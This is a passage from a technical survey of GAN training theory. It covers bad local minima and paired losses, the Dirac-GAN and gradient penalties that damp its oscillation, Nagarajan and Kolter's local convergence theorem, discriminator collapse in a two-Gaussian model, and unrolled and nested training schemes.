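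*Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* gives an example in the plane. The noise z is −1 or +1, the generator outputs zθ, and the weights θ must stay in the square with corners (±1, ±1). The data lie at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), which the generator cannot reach, and the best settings are θ = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The energy distance, which compares average distances between and within two sets of samples, has false local minima at the other two corners. These minima are shallow. The squared energy distance is 2.08 there, against 1.41 at the best corners, and it only has to rise to about 2.10 on the way from one to the other. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability must travel under the best plan to turn one distribution into the other, has no false minima in this example.

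Even the Wasserstein distance is not convex along displacement curves in general, but Bottou and colleagues bounded the violation. Let Δ be twice the average distance of the data from their most central point. If the generator's distributions are closed under displacement, descent can continue until the Wasserstein distance is within 2Δ of its minimum. They call this bound coarse, and it doesn't help in the example with data at −1 and +1. There Δ is 2, so the guarantee ends at a distance of 4, but a generator that always outputs 0 is already at a distance of 1.

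The paper also claimed that the choice of weights was irrelevant, and that a path along which the loss never increases would connect any starting weights to an optimum. Bottou and colleagues correct this in an erratum on the paper's web page. The path is continuous in the space of distributions, but it need not correspond to a continuous path in the weights, for instance because different weights can produce the same distribution. They add that ruling out this possibility is "far from simple".

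The difficulty already appears with a single weight w. Let the generator always output w³ − 3w, and let the cost be the distance of this output from 3. The generator can produce any real number, and the cost is convex in the output. Suppose training starts at w = −1.5, where the output is about 1.1. Increasing w raises the output to 2 at w = −1, after which the output falls. The only other weight with output 2 is w = 2, and increasing w from there raises the output to 3. To move the output smoothly from 1.1 to 3, the weight would have to jump from −1 to 2 when the output reaches 2, but gradient descent stays at −1.

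### How many bad basins, and how pairing removes them

Sun and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that, for n freely moving samples and n distinct data points, the loss has nⁿ − n! bad local minima, all of them strict. The loss reaches its global minimum only when each data point has one sample on it.

The proof is a count. If m generated samples sit on a data point, the discriminator's best output there is 1/(1 + m), and the point contributes ℓ(m)/n to C, where

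ℓ(m) = m log m − (m + 1) log(m + 1)

The first values are ℓ(0) = 0, ℓ(1) = −1.39, ℓ(2) = −1.91 and ℓ(3) = −2.25. A sample away from the data contributes nothing. Every sample added to a data point lowers ℓ, so removing one always raises C, even if the point has too many. Each added sample lowers ℓ by less than the one before, so C would be lower if the samples were spread out over the data points. Sun and colleagues prove the same for any loss that has separate terms for real and generated samples and meets mild conditions. These losses include the hinge and least-squares losses, two common alternatives to the logarithm.

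The paired loss, which Huang and colleagues also used, scores each generated sample yᵢ against a real partner xᵢ. The discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

(1/n) Σ h(s(xᵢ) − s(yᵢ)),  with h(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

Theorem 2 covers any concave h with supremum 0 and h(0) < 0. The loss reaches its minimum, h(0), only when the generated samples match the data. From every arrangement of generated samples, a continuous path leads to a global minimum without the loss rising.

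We can see why by drawing an arrow from the position of each yᵢ to its partner xᵢ. Around a closed loop of arrows, the differences in score add up to zero, so the discriminator cannot make them all large. Because h is concave, the optimum is to make them all zero, and each pair in the loop contributes h(0) to the loss. On arrows outside loops, the discriminator can increase the differences without limit, and those pairs contribute 0. A generated sample outside a loop can therefore move without raising the loss, and when it reaches its partner, its arrow becomes a loop and the loss falls. For example, if the data are at A and B and both samples are at A, the loss stays at −0.35 while the sample paired with B moves towards it, then drops to −0.69 when it arrives. Under the standard loss, both samples at A have the same discriminator output and both contribute to the loss.

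The theorem shows that the paired loss has no such barrier, but the gradient is still zero almost everywhere, because the loss can take only n + 1 values, one for each possible number of pairs in loops. Sun and colleagues note that an algorithm may not be able to follow a descending path even where one exists. Huang and colleagues repeat the point and prove that gradient descent on the paired loss does not always converge without a penalty on the discriminator's slope.

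The fixed pairing also matters, because training draws fresh noise at every step. No generated sample keeps the same real partner, and on average the discriminator compares all pairs of real and generated samples. In the two-point case, this brings the barrier back. With both generated samples at A, two of the four pairs have equal scores, and the loss is −0.35. When one sample leaves A, only one such pair remains, and the loss rises to −0.17 before falling to −0.69 when the sample reaches B. Sun and colleagues' theorem does not cover this averaged loss. They leave repeated data points and the WGAN, whose Lipschitz constraint makes its landscape hard to compute, to future work.

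They do extend both theorems to networks, under assumptions that fill the gap described in the erratum. The generator must be able to map n distinct noise vectors to any n outputs, and whenever those outputs move along a continuous path, some continuous path in the weights must produce that movement. The discriminator must be able to take any values at 2n distinct points. Then the standard loss has at least nⁿ − n! settings of the generator's weights from which no non-increasing path reaches a global minimum. Under the paired loss, a non-increasing path to a global minimum exists from every admissible setting.

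Fully connected networks with suitable smooth activations satisfy these assumptions if the last hidden layer has at least n units in the generator and 2n in the discriminator. For 50,000 images, that means at least 50,000 and 100,000 units. The admissible weights are those for which the generator's last hidden layer gives linearly independent outputs on the n noise vectors, because the generator can then follow any path by adjusting only its final layer. Almost all weights meet this condition, but Sun and colleagues did not prove that they continue to meet it during training. Their theorems also do not cover a discriminator that learns by gradient steps.

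A small experiment suggests that the bad basins can still affect real training. Sun and colleagues trained four-layer networks on 100 points clustered around 0 and 4. Under the standard loss, the generated samples gathered near 0, and the discriminator's outputs approached 1/3 there and 1 at the other cluster. These are the optimal values when there are two data points and both generated samples are stuck on one of them. Training eventually escaped, and it did so faster with wider networks. With the paired loss, it escaped after 800 iterations, about three times as fast as with the standard loss.

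## A GAN with a single data point: rotation, damping and local convergence

Sun and colleagues' theorems about bad basins assume that the discriminator is always at its optimum. When both players learn by gradient steps, training can fail for a different reason, which can be shown with a single data point. In 2018 Mescheder and colleagues introduced the Dirac-GAN, in which each player has a single weight. All the data lie at 0, the generator outputs θ regardless of the noise, and the discriminator's raw score for an input x is φx. The only equilibrium is θ = φ = 0.

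Both players have enough capacity for this problem. The generator matches the data at θ = 0, and the highest value of V that the discriminator can approach is the JSD minus log 4, which is the 2014 theory's measure of difference apart from constants. But when θ is not 0, a steeper slope always separates the two points better, so no φ attains this value and the optimal discriminator that the 2014 proof relies on does not exist.

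### Why training circles

With the 2014 loss, V = −log 2 − log(1 + e^(φθ)), and the gradient flow is

dθ/dt = Dφ,  dφ/dt = −Dθ

where D = 1/(1 + e^(−φθ)) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the generated sample. Near the equilibrium D is about ½, so the Jacobian is

J = [0, ½; −½, 0]

Its eigenvalues satisfy λ² + ¼ = 0, so λ = ±i/2. The linearised flow circles the equilibrium once every 4π ≈ 12.6 units of time. Imaginary eigenvalues leave the fate of the full system open, but a direct calculation settles it:

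d(θ² + φ²)/dt = 2θDφ − 2φDθ = 0

Every trajectory stays on its circle forever, wherever it starts.

Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and φ = 0. The discriminator learns a negative slope, which gives the data a higher score than the generated sample, and the generator moves left. The slope gets steeper as long as θ is positive, so it is steepest at θ = 0, where the generator should stop. The generator overshoots to −1 as the slope flattens, then the slope reverses and the same thing happens in the other direction.

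Some obvious remedies do not help. If the discriminator also has a bias, so that its score is φx + b, then θ² + φ² is still constant. If the discriminator learns s times as fast as the generator, the eigenvalues become ±i√s/2, so the rotation is faster but still undamped. The paired loss, which removes the bad basins of the previous section, gives the same two equations here because there is only one real sample to pair with the generated one. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* proves that training with this loss also circles.

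With Goodfellow and colleagues' alternative generator objective, the flow converges, but very slowly. The eigenvalues are still ±i/2, but the terms the linear approximation drops now pull the trajectory inwards. By Mescheder and colleagues' formula, the distance to the equilibrium eventually shrinks like √(8/t). At that rate, going from a distance of 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 79,000 units of time, or 6,300 turns.

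### Friction from a slope penalty

Near the equilibrium, nothing in V pushes the discriminator's slope towards zero. Even if the generator sits exactly on the data, V is the same for every φ. Mescheder and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty (γ/2)φ² from the discriminator's objective, where γ sets its strength. This adds −γφ to dφ/dt, and the Jacobian becomes

J = [0, ½; −½, −γ]

with eigenvalues

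λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼)

For every positive γ, both have negative real parts, so the flow converges locally. Eliminating φ from the linearised equations gives the equation of a spring with friction:

d²θ/dt² + γ dθ/dt + θ/4 = 0

For γ = 0.1 the eigenvalues are about −0.05 ± 0.5i, and the trajectory makes one or two turns while its distance shrinks by a factor of e. For γ = 1 both eigenvalues are −½ and the trajectory no longer rotates. Increasing γ beyond 1 slows convergence. For γ = 10 the eigenvalues are about −9.98 and −0.025, so the slope settles almost at once, but the generator approaches 0 twenty times more slowly than for γ = 1.

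### Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem

A year before the Dirac-GAN, Nagarajan and Kolter had proved that gradient flow converges locally for a broad class of GANs without any penalty. They use the general value function of the previous section, with raw score s and a concave function f, and consider an equilibrium (θ⋆, φ⋆). Their theorem needs four assumptions:

1. The case is realizable, which means that the generator at θ⋆ reproduces the data distribution. The raw score at φ⋆ is zero on all the data, so D = ½ there.
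2. f′(0) is not zero and f″(0) is negative. For the 2014 loss they are ½ and −¼.
3. Two matrices, K_DD and K_DG, have full rank, except in directions that lead to other, equivalent equilibria.
4. All generators close to θ⋆ put their probability on the same region as the data.

The matrices are

K_DD = E_data[∇s ∇sᵀ],  K_DG = ∂/∂θ E_g[∇s]

where ∇s is the column of derivatives of the score with respect to φ, and everything is evaluated at the equilibrium. K_DD measures how strongly changes in φ move the scores of the data. It is closely related to the tangent kernel: for n equally likely data points, its non-zero eigenvalues are those of the discriminator's kernel matrix divided by n. K_DG measures how strongly a change in the generator shows up in the discriminator's gradient.

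Write u for θ − θ⋆ and v for φ − φ⋆. For the 2014 loss, the linearised flow is

du/dt = ½K_DGᵀv,  dv/dt = −½K_DG u − ½K_DD v

As in the linear example, V is flat in θ when the discriminator outputs 0 for every sample. The generator therefore has no term of its own in du/dt, and the nearby concavity does not affect the linearised flow.

Stability follows from the same distance argument as for convex-concave games. The two coupling terms cancel, which leaves

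d/dt ½(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) = −½vᵀK_DD v

In the full-rank case, the right-hand side is negative unless v = 0. If v = 0 but u ≠ 0, then dv/dt = −½K_DG u is non-zero, because K_DG u is non-zero whenever u is. So v immediately moves away from zero, and the distance starts to shrink again. The damping comes from K_DD and reaches the generator, which has no damping term of its own, through K_DG.

The theorem also bounds the rate of convergence. Let k and K be the smallest non-zero and the largest eigenvalue of K_DD, and g the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of K_DGᵀK_DG. For the 2014 loss, every complex eigenvalue that matters for convergence has a real part of at most −k/4, and every real one is at most −kg/(2(kK + g)). Convergence can therefore be slow if damping is weak in even one direction (small k) or if some error in the generator has little effect on the discriminator (small g).

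Nagarajan and Kolter also prove a version for a generator that cannot reproduce the data. This version requires the discriminator to be linear in its weights φ, with score φ·Φ(x) for a fixed list of features Φ. At the equilibrium, each feature has the same average over the generated samples as over the data, but the two distributions may otherwise differ.

### Why the damping vanishes in the Dirac-GAN

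In the Dirac-GAN, ∂s/∂φ = x, and x is 0 on all the data, so K_DD = 0, while K_DG = 1. Changing φ leaves the score of the data at 0, so the curvature of the logarithm, which provided all the damping in the function-space calculation for n points, provides none here. Changing the shape of the discriminator restores the damping. Mescheder and colleagues give the example of a score φeˣ, which also has a single weight. Its derivative ∂s/∂φ = eˣ is 1 at the data, so K_DD = 1 and the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.43i.

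The Dirac-GAN violates the theorem's fourth assumption, because any change in θ moves the generated sample off the data, so it does not contradict the theorem. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved the result under a weaker version of this assumption, in which nearby generators may leave the region of the data if the discriminator's score stays zero there too. They credit Mescheder with pointing out a condition missing from an early draft, and with using a GAN with a single data point to show why that condition is needed.

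Mescheder and colleagues argue that the problem with a single data point also arises with images. Natural images probably lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The scores of real images determine how the discriminator varies along this surface, but they don't constrain its slope in directions that lead off it. That slope can therefore push the generator's images off the surface even after they have reached it.

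A little spread in the data adds little damping. If we add normal noise with standard deviation σ to both the real and the generated samples, then K_DD = σ² and the eigenvalues are −σ²/4 ± √(σ⁴/16 − ¼). With σ = 0.1 they are about −0.0025 ± 0.5i. The flow converges, as the theorem guarantees, but it makes about 32 turns while the distance shrinks by a factor of e. The rotation disappears only when σ reaches √2.

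### Why the WGAN can cycle

For the WGAN, f(t) = t and f″(0) = 0. The damping term in the Jacobian is 2f″(0)K_DD, so it vanishes however well the discriminator's weights control the scores of the data. Nagarajan and Kolter show this with normally distributed data, where the supports of the two distributions cause no trouble. Take standard normal data and noise, a generator G(z) = az and a score wx². Then V = w(1 − a²), and

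dw/dt = 1 − a²,  da/dt = 2wa

The correct generator has a = 1. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the second half of a trajectory starting at w = 0 with a slightly below 1 mirrors the first half, so the trajectory returns to its starting point. The equations also have a conserved quantity, w² + a²/2 − log a, whose level curves are closed loops around the equilibrium. If a starts at 0.5 with w = 0, the standard deviation of the generated samples swings between 0.5 and about 1.61 forever.

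With the 2014 loss, the same two networks converge. K_DD is the average of x⁴, which is 3, and K_DG = 2. The eigenvalues are −0.75 ± 0.66i.

Training does not always remove the cycle by enforcing the WGAN's Lipschitz constraint. A widely used variant, WGAN-GP, penalises the discriminator when its slope differs in size from 1. On the Dirac-GAN this penalty is (γ/2)(|φ| − 1)², and it gives

d/dt ½(θ² + φ²) = γ|φ|(1 − |φ|)

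The distance to the equilibrium grows whenever |φ| is between 0 and 1, so the flow cannot settle at the equilibrium. The distance shrinks when |φ| exceeds 1. If the penalty is weak, averaging over one turn shows that trajectories from inside and outside approach a limit cycle with a radius of about 4/π ≈ 1.27. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with finite steps does not converge either. They suggest that WGAN-GP may work well on images because it circles close enough to the equilibrium.

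### Nagarajan and Kolter's regulariser

Nagarajan and Kolter's own remedy changes the generator's objective. The generator minimises

V + η‖∂V/∂φ‖²

where η is a positive constant. The added term is large when the discriminator has a strong incentive to change, so the generator gets some foresight: it prefers weights to which the discriminator will not react much. The equilibrium stays where it was, because the gradient ∂V/∂φ is zero there.

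On the Dirac-GAN, ∂V/∂φ is about −θ/2 near the equilibrium, and the added term is ηθ²/4. This pulls the generator towards 0 even when the discriminator is flat. The eigenvalues are

λ = −η/4 ± √(η²/16 − ¼)

so η = 2 has the same effect as a slope penalty with γ = 1, except that the friction now acts on the generator.

In general, the regulariser adds a damping term proportional to K_DGᵀK_DG to the generator's equation. This term does not need f″(0) to be negative. Under assumptions adapted to the WGAN, Nagarajan and Kolter prove that it converges locally for any positive η. For the 2014 loss, they keep the four assumptions and require η to be less than 1/K, where K is again the largest eigenvalue of K_DD. In the example with normal data, η must stay below 1/3. The limit on η keeps the new term from reversing the generator's response to the discriminator.

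### The R1 and R2 penalties and Theorem 4.1

For general discriminators, Mescheder and colleagues turn the slope penalty into two versions:

R₁ = (γ/2) E_data‖∂s/∂x‖²,  R₂ = (γ/2) E_g‖∂s/∂x‖²

R₁ penalises the slope of the discriminator's score at real samples, and R₂ penalises it at generated samples. The discriminator maximises V minus one of these penalties. On the Dirac-GAN, both reduce to (γ/2)φ².

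Either penalty changes the damping matrix from ½K_DD to ½K_DD + L_DD, where

L_DD = γ E_data[(∂²s/∂φ∂x)(∂²s/∂φ∂x)ᵀ]

This matrix measures how strongly changes in φ alter the slope at the data. For the Dirac-GAN, it equals γ. A direction in the discriminator's weights is now damped if it changes either the score of the data or the slope there. This covers the slopes that lead off the data surface, and the assumption about the generator's support is no longer necessary.

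The theorem must also allow for networks with more than one equilibrium, since few have just one. Suppose that the data and the noise both have a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, and the generator multiplies the noise by a matrix. Every rotation matrix reproduces the data distribution exactly. These matrices form a circle in the space of weights, so moving in a straight line from any of them leaves the circle. Nagarajan and Kolter's third assumption allows only straight lines of equivalent equilibria. They concede that the equivalent equilibria of real networks may not lie on straight lines, but in their own theorem on normal data they overlook the rotations and treat the equilibrium as isolated, which is correct only in one dimension.

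Mescheder and colleagues allow curved sets. Let M_G contain all θ for which the generator reproduces the data distribution, and M_D all φ for which both the score and its slope are zero on the data. Their Theorem 4.1 makes the following assumptions:

1. The generator at θ⋆ reproduces the data, and the score at φ⋆ is zero on the data and in a neighbourhood around them.
2. f′(0) is not zero and f″(0) is negative.
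3. Near the equilibrium, M_G and M_D are smooth surfaces. Moving φ off M_D changes the score or the slope at the data to first order, and moving θ off M_G changes E_g[∇s] to first order.

Then training with R₁ or R₂ converges exponentially to a point of M_G × M_D if it starts close enough to (θ⋆, φ⋆). This holds for both simultaneous and alternating steps if they are small enough. It also holds for the WGAN if M_D contains all φ with zero slope on the data, because L_DD provides damping even when f″(0) = 0.

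The table compares several remedies on the Dirac-GAN with the 2014 loss. Consensus optimisation, from Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger's 2017 paper, makes both players reduce the size of both gradients.

| Remedy | Eigenvalues | Rotation ends at |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±i/2 | never |
| Noise with standard deviation σ | −σ²/4 ± √(σ⁴/16 − ¼) | σ = √2 |
| R₁ or R₂ with strength γ | −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼) | γ = 1 |
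| Nagarajan and Kolter's regulariser with strength η | −η/4 ± √(η²/16 − ¼) | η = 2 |
| Consensus optimisation with strength γ | −γ/4 ± i/2 | never |

The table shows ways to ensure local convergence besides added noise and zero-centred penalties such as R₁, which *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, presents as the only two. Consensus optimisation can create new points of attraction that are not equilibria of the game, a drawback that the linear analysis at the equilibrium does not reveal.

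Some GANs also converge without any remedy. Mescheder and colleagues give the Dirac-GAN a quadratic score, φx − cx², where c is a third weight. If c is positive, the score has a peak near the data, and moving away from the peak lowers the generator's score even if the discriminator doesn't change. Along the flow, c never decreases, and (θ² + φ²)/2 + c² stays constant. Training that starts at θ = 1 with φ = c = 0 therefore spirals in to θ = φ = 0 with c = 1/√2. In Mescheder and colleagues' experiment with data on a circle in the plane, both training without a penalty and WGAN-GP found a solution of this kind. The researchers do not know under what conditions such solutions exist for high-dimensional data.

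### How much a local proof gives

A local theorem gives a rate of convergence near the solution, but the rate can be very different elsewhere. The Dirac-GAN with γ = 1 is an unusually good case, because the penalty makes θ² + φ² decrease from every starting point and the flow converges to the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, if the discriminator starts flat, the generator halves its distance to the equilibrium in about 3.4 units of time. From θ = 10, it takes about 260 units to reach θ = 5, because the discriminator gives the generated sample a probability of being real so close to zero that the generator's gradient almost vanishes.

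For larger networks, the theorems guarantee that some region of convergence exists, but they do not give its size or show that training will reach it. Theorem 4.1 cannot explain why adding R₂ to R₁ stabilised Huang and colleagues' training on StackedMNIST, because the two penalties have identical second derivatives at the equilibrium. Nagarajan and Kolter also point out that their analysis does not show that an equilibrium exists.

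Researchers continue to use the Dirac-GAN to justify new training methods. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* adds a penalty (α/2)(θ − θ̄)² to the generator's objective, where θ̄ is a running average of θ that follows it at a rate ε. With f′(0) = ½ and equal learning rates of 1 for the two players, the eigenvalues are the roots of

λ³ + (α + ε)λ² + λ/4 + ε/4 = 0

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, all roots of a cubic with positive coefficients have negative real parts if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds that of the two outer ones. Here the condition is (α + ε)/4 > ε/4, which holds for any positive α, so training converges locally. The speed of convergence still depends on the running average. For α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the slowest eigenvalue is about −0.01, so the running average takes about 100 units of time to reduce its error by a factor of e.

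Convergence to a set of equilibria also guarantees a good generator only if every equilibrium in the set is good. In Theorem 4.1, every point of M_G reproduces the data. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) analyses a model in which the equilibria again form a manifold, but this manifold includes both perfect recovery of the data and a point of total failure. To first order, the dynamics do not correct small movements along the manifold, and the Jacobian in the remaining directions determines whether a given part of the manifold attracts nearby trajectories. Training that converges to this manifold may therefore stop at a generator that has learned only part of the data's structure.

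## A mixture of two Gaussians: an optimal discriminator against a partly trained one

The Dirac-GAN has no optimal discriminator, so it cannot show how much the 2014 proof relies on assuming one. In *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, Li, Mądry and colleagues built a small model in which the optimal discriminator exists and is easy to compute. This let them train the same generator against the optimal discriminator and against one updated by gradient steps.

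### The model and its convergence theorem

The data come from an equal mixture of two normal distributions on the line, each with variance 1. The generator has the same form, and its weights are its two means. The discriminator outputs 1 on two disjoint intervals and 0 everywhere else, so its weights are the four endpoints. The value function is

V = E_data[D(x)] + E_g[1 − D(x)]

V is 1 plus the integral of F(x) = p_data(x) − p_g(x) over the discriminator's two intervals, and it is largest when the intervals cover exactly the points where F is positive. F is a linear combination of four normal densities of equal variance, so it has at most three zeros and is positive on at most two intervals, which may extend to infinity. Two intervals are therefore enough for the discriminator to reach the optimum, where V equals 1 plus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

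Theorem 4.1 covers gradient descent on the generator's means against the optimal discriminator. If the two true means lie between −C and C and are at least δ apart, and the same holds for the generator's two initial means, then for small δ and a suitable step size the generator comes within a total variation distance of δ of the data. The number of steps is polynomial in 1/δ and e^(C²).

The distance is neither convex nor smooth in the means, so Li and colleagues instead show that a step makes progress if the gradient changes by less than its own magnitude during the step. They also show that the generator's means never come closer together than δ. For example, if both lie close together between the true means, the optimal discriminator covers two outer half-lines. The mean further to the right is then pulled more strongly to the right, so the gap widens. Two equal means would have equal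 gradients and never separate, so the theorem requires an initial gap.

The choice of loss also helps. In the earlier example with data points A and B and both samples at A, C rose while one sample crossed to B. The total variation distance is ½ both at the start and halfway, then 0 at the end, so the sample crosses a plateau. With normal distributions, the plateau has a slope because the distributions overlap, but it can be tiny. With true means at −10 and 10 and both generator means near 10, the initial gradient is about 4 × 10⁻²³. Such small gradients are why the number of steps includes the factor e^(C²).

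### How gradient steps destroy the discriminator

In function space, gradient ascent would raise D(x) wherever F(x) is positive. With intervals, only the endpoints can move. For an interval from ℓ to r, the gradient flow is

dℓ/dt = −F(ℓ),  dr/dt = F(r)

If F is negative throughout an interval, both ends move inwards until they meet. Li and colleagues call this discriminator collapse.

In one example, the true means are −2 and 2, the generator's are −1 and 2.5, and one discriminator interval runs from −1 to 0.2. F is about −0.08 at the left end and −0.05 at the right. The optimal discriminator covers everything below about −1.5 and from about 0.66 to 2.24. To reach either region, the interval would first have to expand over points where F is negative, which lowers V. V is not concave in the endpoints, and with the generator held fixed, gradient ascent shrinks the interval to nothing in about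 7 units of time, so taking more ascent steps does not help.

A collapsed interval contributes nothing to the generator's gradient. By the equations above, it could reopen if the generator moved enough to make F positive there, although Li and colleagues write that it never can. But once both intervals have collapsed at points where F is negative, the generator stops moving, F stops changing, and training makes no further progress. This happened in their example when both players took gradient steps.

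To find out how common such failures are, they set the true means to −0.5 and 0.5 and started the generator's means from a grid of values between −1 and 1. For each starting point, they drew 120 random sets of intervals and ran 3,000 iterations with a step size of 0.3. A run succeeded if the final total variation distance was below 0.1. The optimal discriminator always succeeded unless the generator's two means started out equal. With gradient steps for both players, most runs failed. Some oscillated wildly before the two means merged, and others stopped at wrong values because the gradient vanished. The evidence for these failures is a simulation, while the success of the optimal discriminator is also supported by a proof.

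Lost modes are hard to detect in this experiment. The true means are only one standard deviation apart, so the data density has a single peak. A generator with both means at 0 has a total variation distance of only 0.058 from the data, so it would count as a success by the stated criterion. Li and colleagues report failure for equal means, so they probably applied the threshold to a differently scaled distance, such as the integral of |F|, which is twice as large.

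Putting an absolute value around V in the loss does not change the dynamics with an optimal discriminator. In experiments with this loss, gradient steps succeeded more often, but intervals still collapsed and many runs failed.

### Unrolling the discriminator's steps

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a compromise between using the current discriminator and using the optimal one. Starting from the current weights φ, the algorithm computes K ascent steps of the discriminator to reach weights φ_K, then updates the generator by descending V(θ, φ_K). It then resets the discriminator to φ and updates it with one ordinary step.

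Because φ_K depends on θ, the generator's gradient has two terms:

∂V/∂θ + (∂φ_K/∂θ)ᵀ ∂V/∂φ

with both derivatives of V taken at (θ, φ_K). The first term is the one the generator uses if the discriminator simply takes K steps before each generator step, as in the 2014 algorithm. The second accounts for how the discriminator would react to a change in the generator. It vanishes if the discriminator reaches its optimum, where ∂V/∂φ is zero.

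The Dirac-GAN shows what the second term does. Near the equilibrium, V is −φθ/2 plus a constant, so K steps of size s turn φ into φ − Ksθ/2. The generator's objective becomes

−φθ/2 + Ksθ²/4

The added term is the one Nagarajan and Kolter's regulariser adds when η = Ks, so unrolling damps the rotation. Looking ahead without the second term damps it half as much.

On a ring of eight Gaussians in the plane, an ordinary GAN moved from one Gaussian to the next without settling, while a GAN trained with 10 unrolling steps converged. Metz and colleagues also trained deliberately small networks on StackedMNIST. The table shows how many of the 1,000 kinds of image the generator produced on average.

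| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| One half | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |

Larger networks covered all 1,000 kinds without unrolling. A single unrolling step sometimes made results worse. On coloured digits, for example, the range of colours matched the data less closely, perhaps because the step introduced oscillations. The computation needed for each training step grows in proportion to K, the number of unrolling steps.

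In the two-Gaussian model, Li and colleagues found that training with five unrolling steps succeeded more often than ordinary training but still often failed. Unrolling computes where gradient ascent will take the discriminator, and gradient ascent makes a badly placed interval collapse.

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, proved a convergence theorem for a discriminator that restarts from fresh random weights before every generator step and then takes T ascent steps. The generator's loss, averaged over the restarts, is a function of θ alone. Under smoothness assumptions, stochastic gradient descent on this loss makes almost steady progress towards a stationary point and cannot enter a limit cycle. But the generator need not match the data at that point, and the constants in the bound can grow exponentially with T if V is not concave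 in φ. In experiments with small networks and T = 15, the generator covered all eight Gaussians of the ring in each of 10 runs. Restarting would also replace collapsed intervals in Li and colleagues' model, though the new intervals could collapse too.

### A discriminator that gradient ascent can train

Kontonis, Liu and Tzamos (2020), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of SGD in GANs*, proved that gradient steps suffice if the discriminator has the right form. Their data are outputs of a one-layer network, ψ(W⋆z), where z is standard normal in d dimensions, ψ is a known function and W⋆ is an unknown d × d matrix. The generator is ψ(Wz). The value function is that of 2014. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

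1. There is a region on which ψ is invertible and into which W⋆z falls with at least some constant probability.
2. W⋆W⋆ᵀ and its inverse are within a constant distance of the identity matrix, where W starts.

Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, d²/ε² real samples and d⁴/ε⁶ gradient updates are enough to bring the generator within total variation distance ε of the data, with probability 99%. This number of samples is close to the minimum that any method needs.

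The discriminator first checks whether a sample comes from the invertible region. If not, it outputs ½. If so, it inverts ψ to recover y = Wz or W⋆z and computes the raw score yᵀMy + b, where the matrix M and the number b are its weights. When ψ is invertible everywhere, discriminators of this form include the optimal one, as the quadratic score did in Guo and Mounjid's example. For the common activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the optimal discriminator would need 2^d separate cases, and this design keeps only the case where every coordinate is positive. If the coordinates are independent, that case has probability 2^(−d), or about 0.001 for d = 10, so the first assumption is restrictive for ReLU in high dimensions.

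Kontonis and colleagues use a nested algorithm, although they call it "vanilla" stochastic gradient descent-ascent. Before each generator step, it trains the discriminator from scratch for about d²/ε² steps, whereas the 2014 experiments took one discriminator step per generator step. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm takes 10,000 discriminator steps for each of a million generator steps.

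The proof works on two levels. On the inner level, W is fixed and the raw score is linear in M and b, so V is concave in them. Kontonis and colleagues show that V is strongly concave within a bounded set, meaning it curves downwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. V therefore has a single maximum there, and the inner loop brings M and b within about ε of it. After each step, a projection returns the weights to the bounded set if they have left it.

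At the outer level, the generator should update W by gradient descent on the maximum of V over M and b. The gradient of this maximum is the gradient of V with the best discriminator held fixed, as in the subgradient step of 2014. An error in M and b changes the generator's gradient by at most a constant times that error, so an almost optimal discriminator gives an almost correct gradient. A version of stochastic gradient descent that still works with this small bias then reaches an approximate stationary point in about d²/ε⁴ generator steps.

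It remains to show that stationary points are good. In one dimension, with ψ(y) = y and an optimal discriminator, the derivative with respect to w is

(w/w⋆² − 1/w) · E[D*(wz)z²]

The average is positive, so the derivative vanishes only at w = w⋆ and w = −w⋆, which give the same distribution. The objective is not convex, but it has no suboptimal stationary points. The inner loop leaves only a small error, which limits the lower-bound problem Goodfellow raised in December 2014.

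### Form, speed and target

The target alone does not explain the failures in Li and colleagues' model, since the optimal discriminator succeeds on the same data. Nor must a discriminator be optimal at every step to learn a mixture of two Gaussians. Farnia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *GAT-GMM*, used a Wasserstein-type loss and gave the discriminator the raw score

½xᵀMx + log[(e^(b₁·x) + e^(b₂·x)) / (e^(b₃·x) + e^(b₄·x))]

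A penalty keeps the weights M and b₁ to b₄ near fixed values. If the penalty is strong enough, the objective is strongly concave in these weights, and taking one discriminator step per generator step provably reaches an approximate stationary point. For two symmetric Gaussians, the true mixture is the only exact stationary point if the generator's components stay far enough apart.

Farnia and colleagues tested this on a well-separated mixture in 20 dimensions. Their method's error, measured as the squared Wasserstein distance between the true and learned components, was 0.0061, compared with 0.0062 for expectation-maximisation, the classical method for such mixtures, and 0.338 for an ordinary neural GAN. When they kept their own generator and changed only the form of the discriminator, to a neural network, training was much slower and less stable.

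The discriminator's speed matters once its form is right. Farnia and colleagues' theorem gives the discriminator a step size at least eight times the generator's, and the nested algorithm gives it thousands of steps. If the discriminator uses intervals, no speed is enough, because it may collapse even when it finishes its ascent. Unequal learning rates therefore help only if ascent leads to a good discriminator.

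Kontonis and colleagues take the divergence of one-to-one training in a related WGAN as strong evidence that nested training is necessary. Two theorems limit that conclusion, one by Farnia and colleagues and the other by Lei, Lee and colleagues (2019). *SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs*, the 2019 paper, shows that alternating steps learn a one-layer generator if the WGAN's discriminator has a quadratic score and a penalty on its weights, which supplies the curvature that the WGAN otherwise lacks.

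A linear discriminator is easy to train, but it can also be too simple to give the generator any information. Lei and colleagues point out that it compares only the averages of the real and generated data, and a one-layer tanh generator has an average output of zero whatever its weights.

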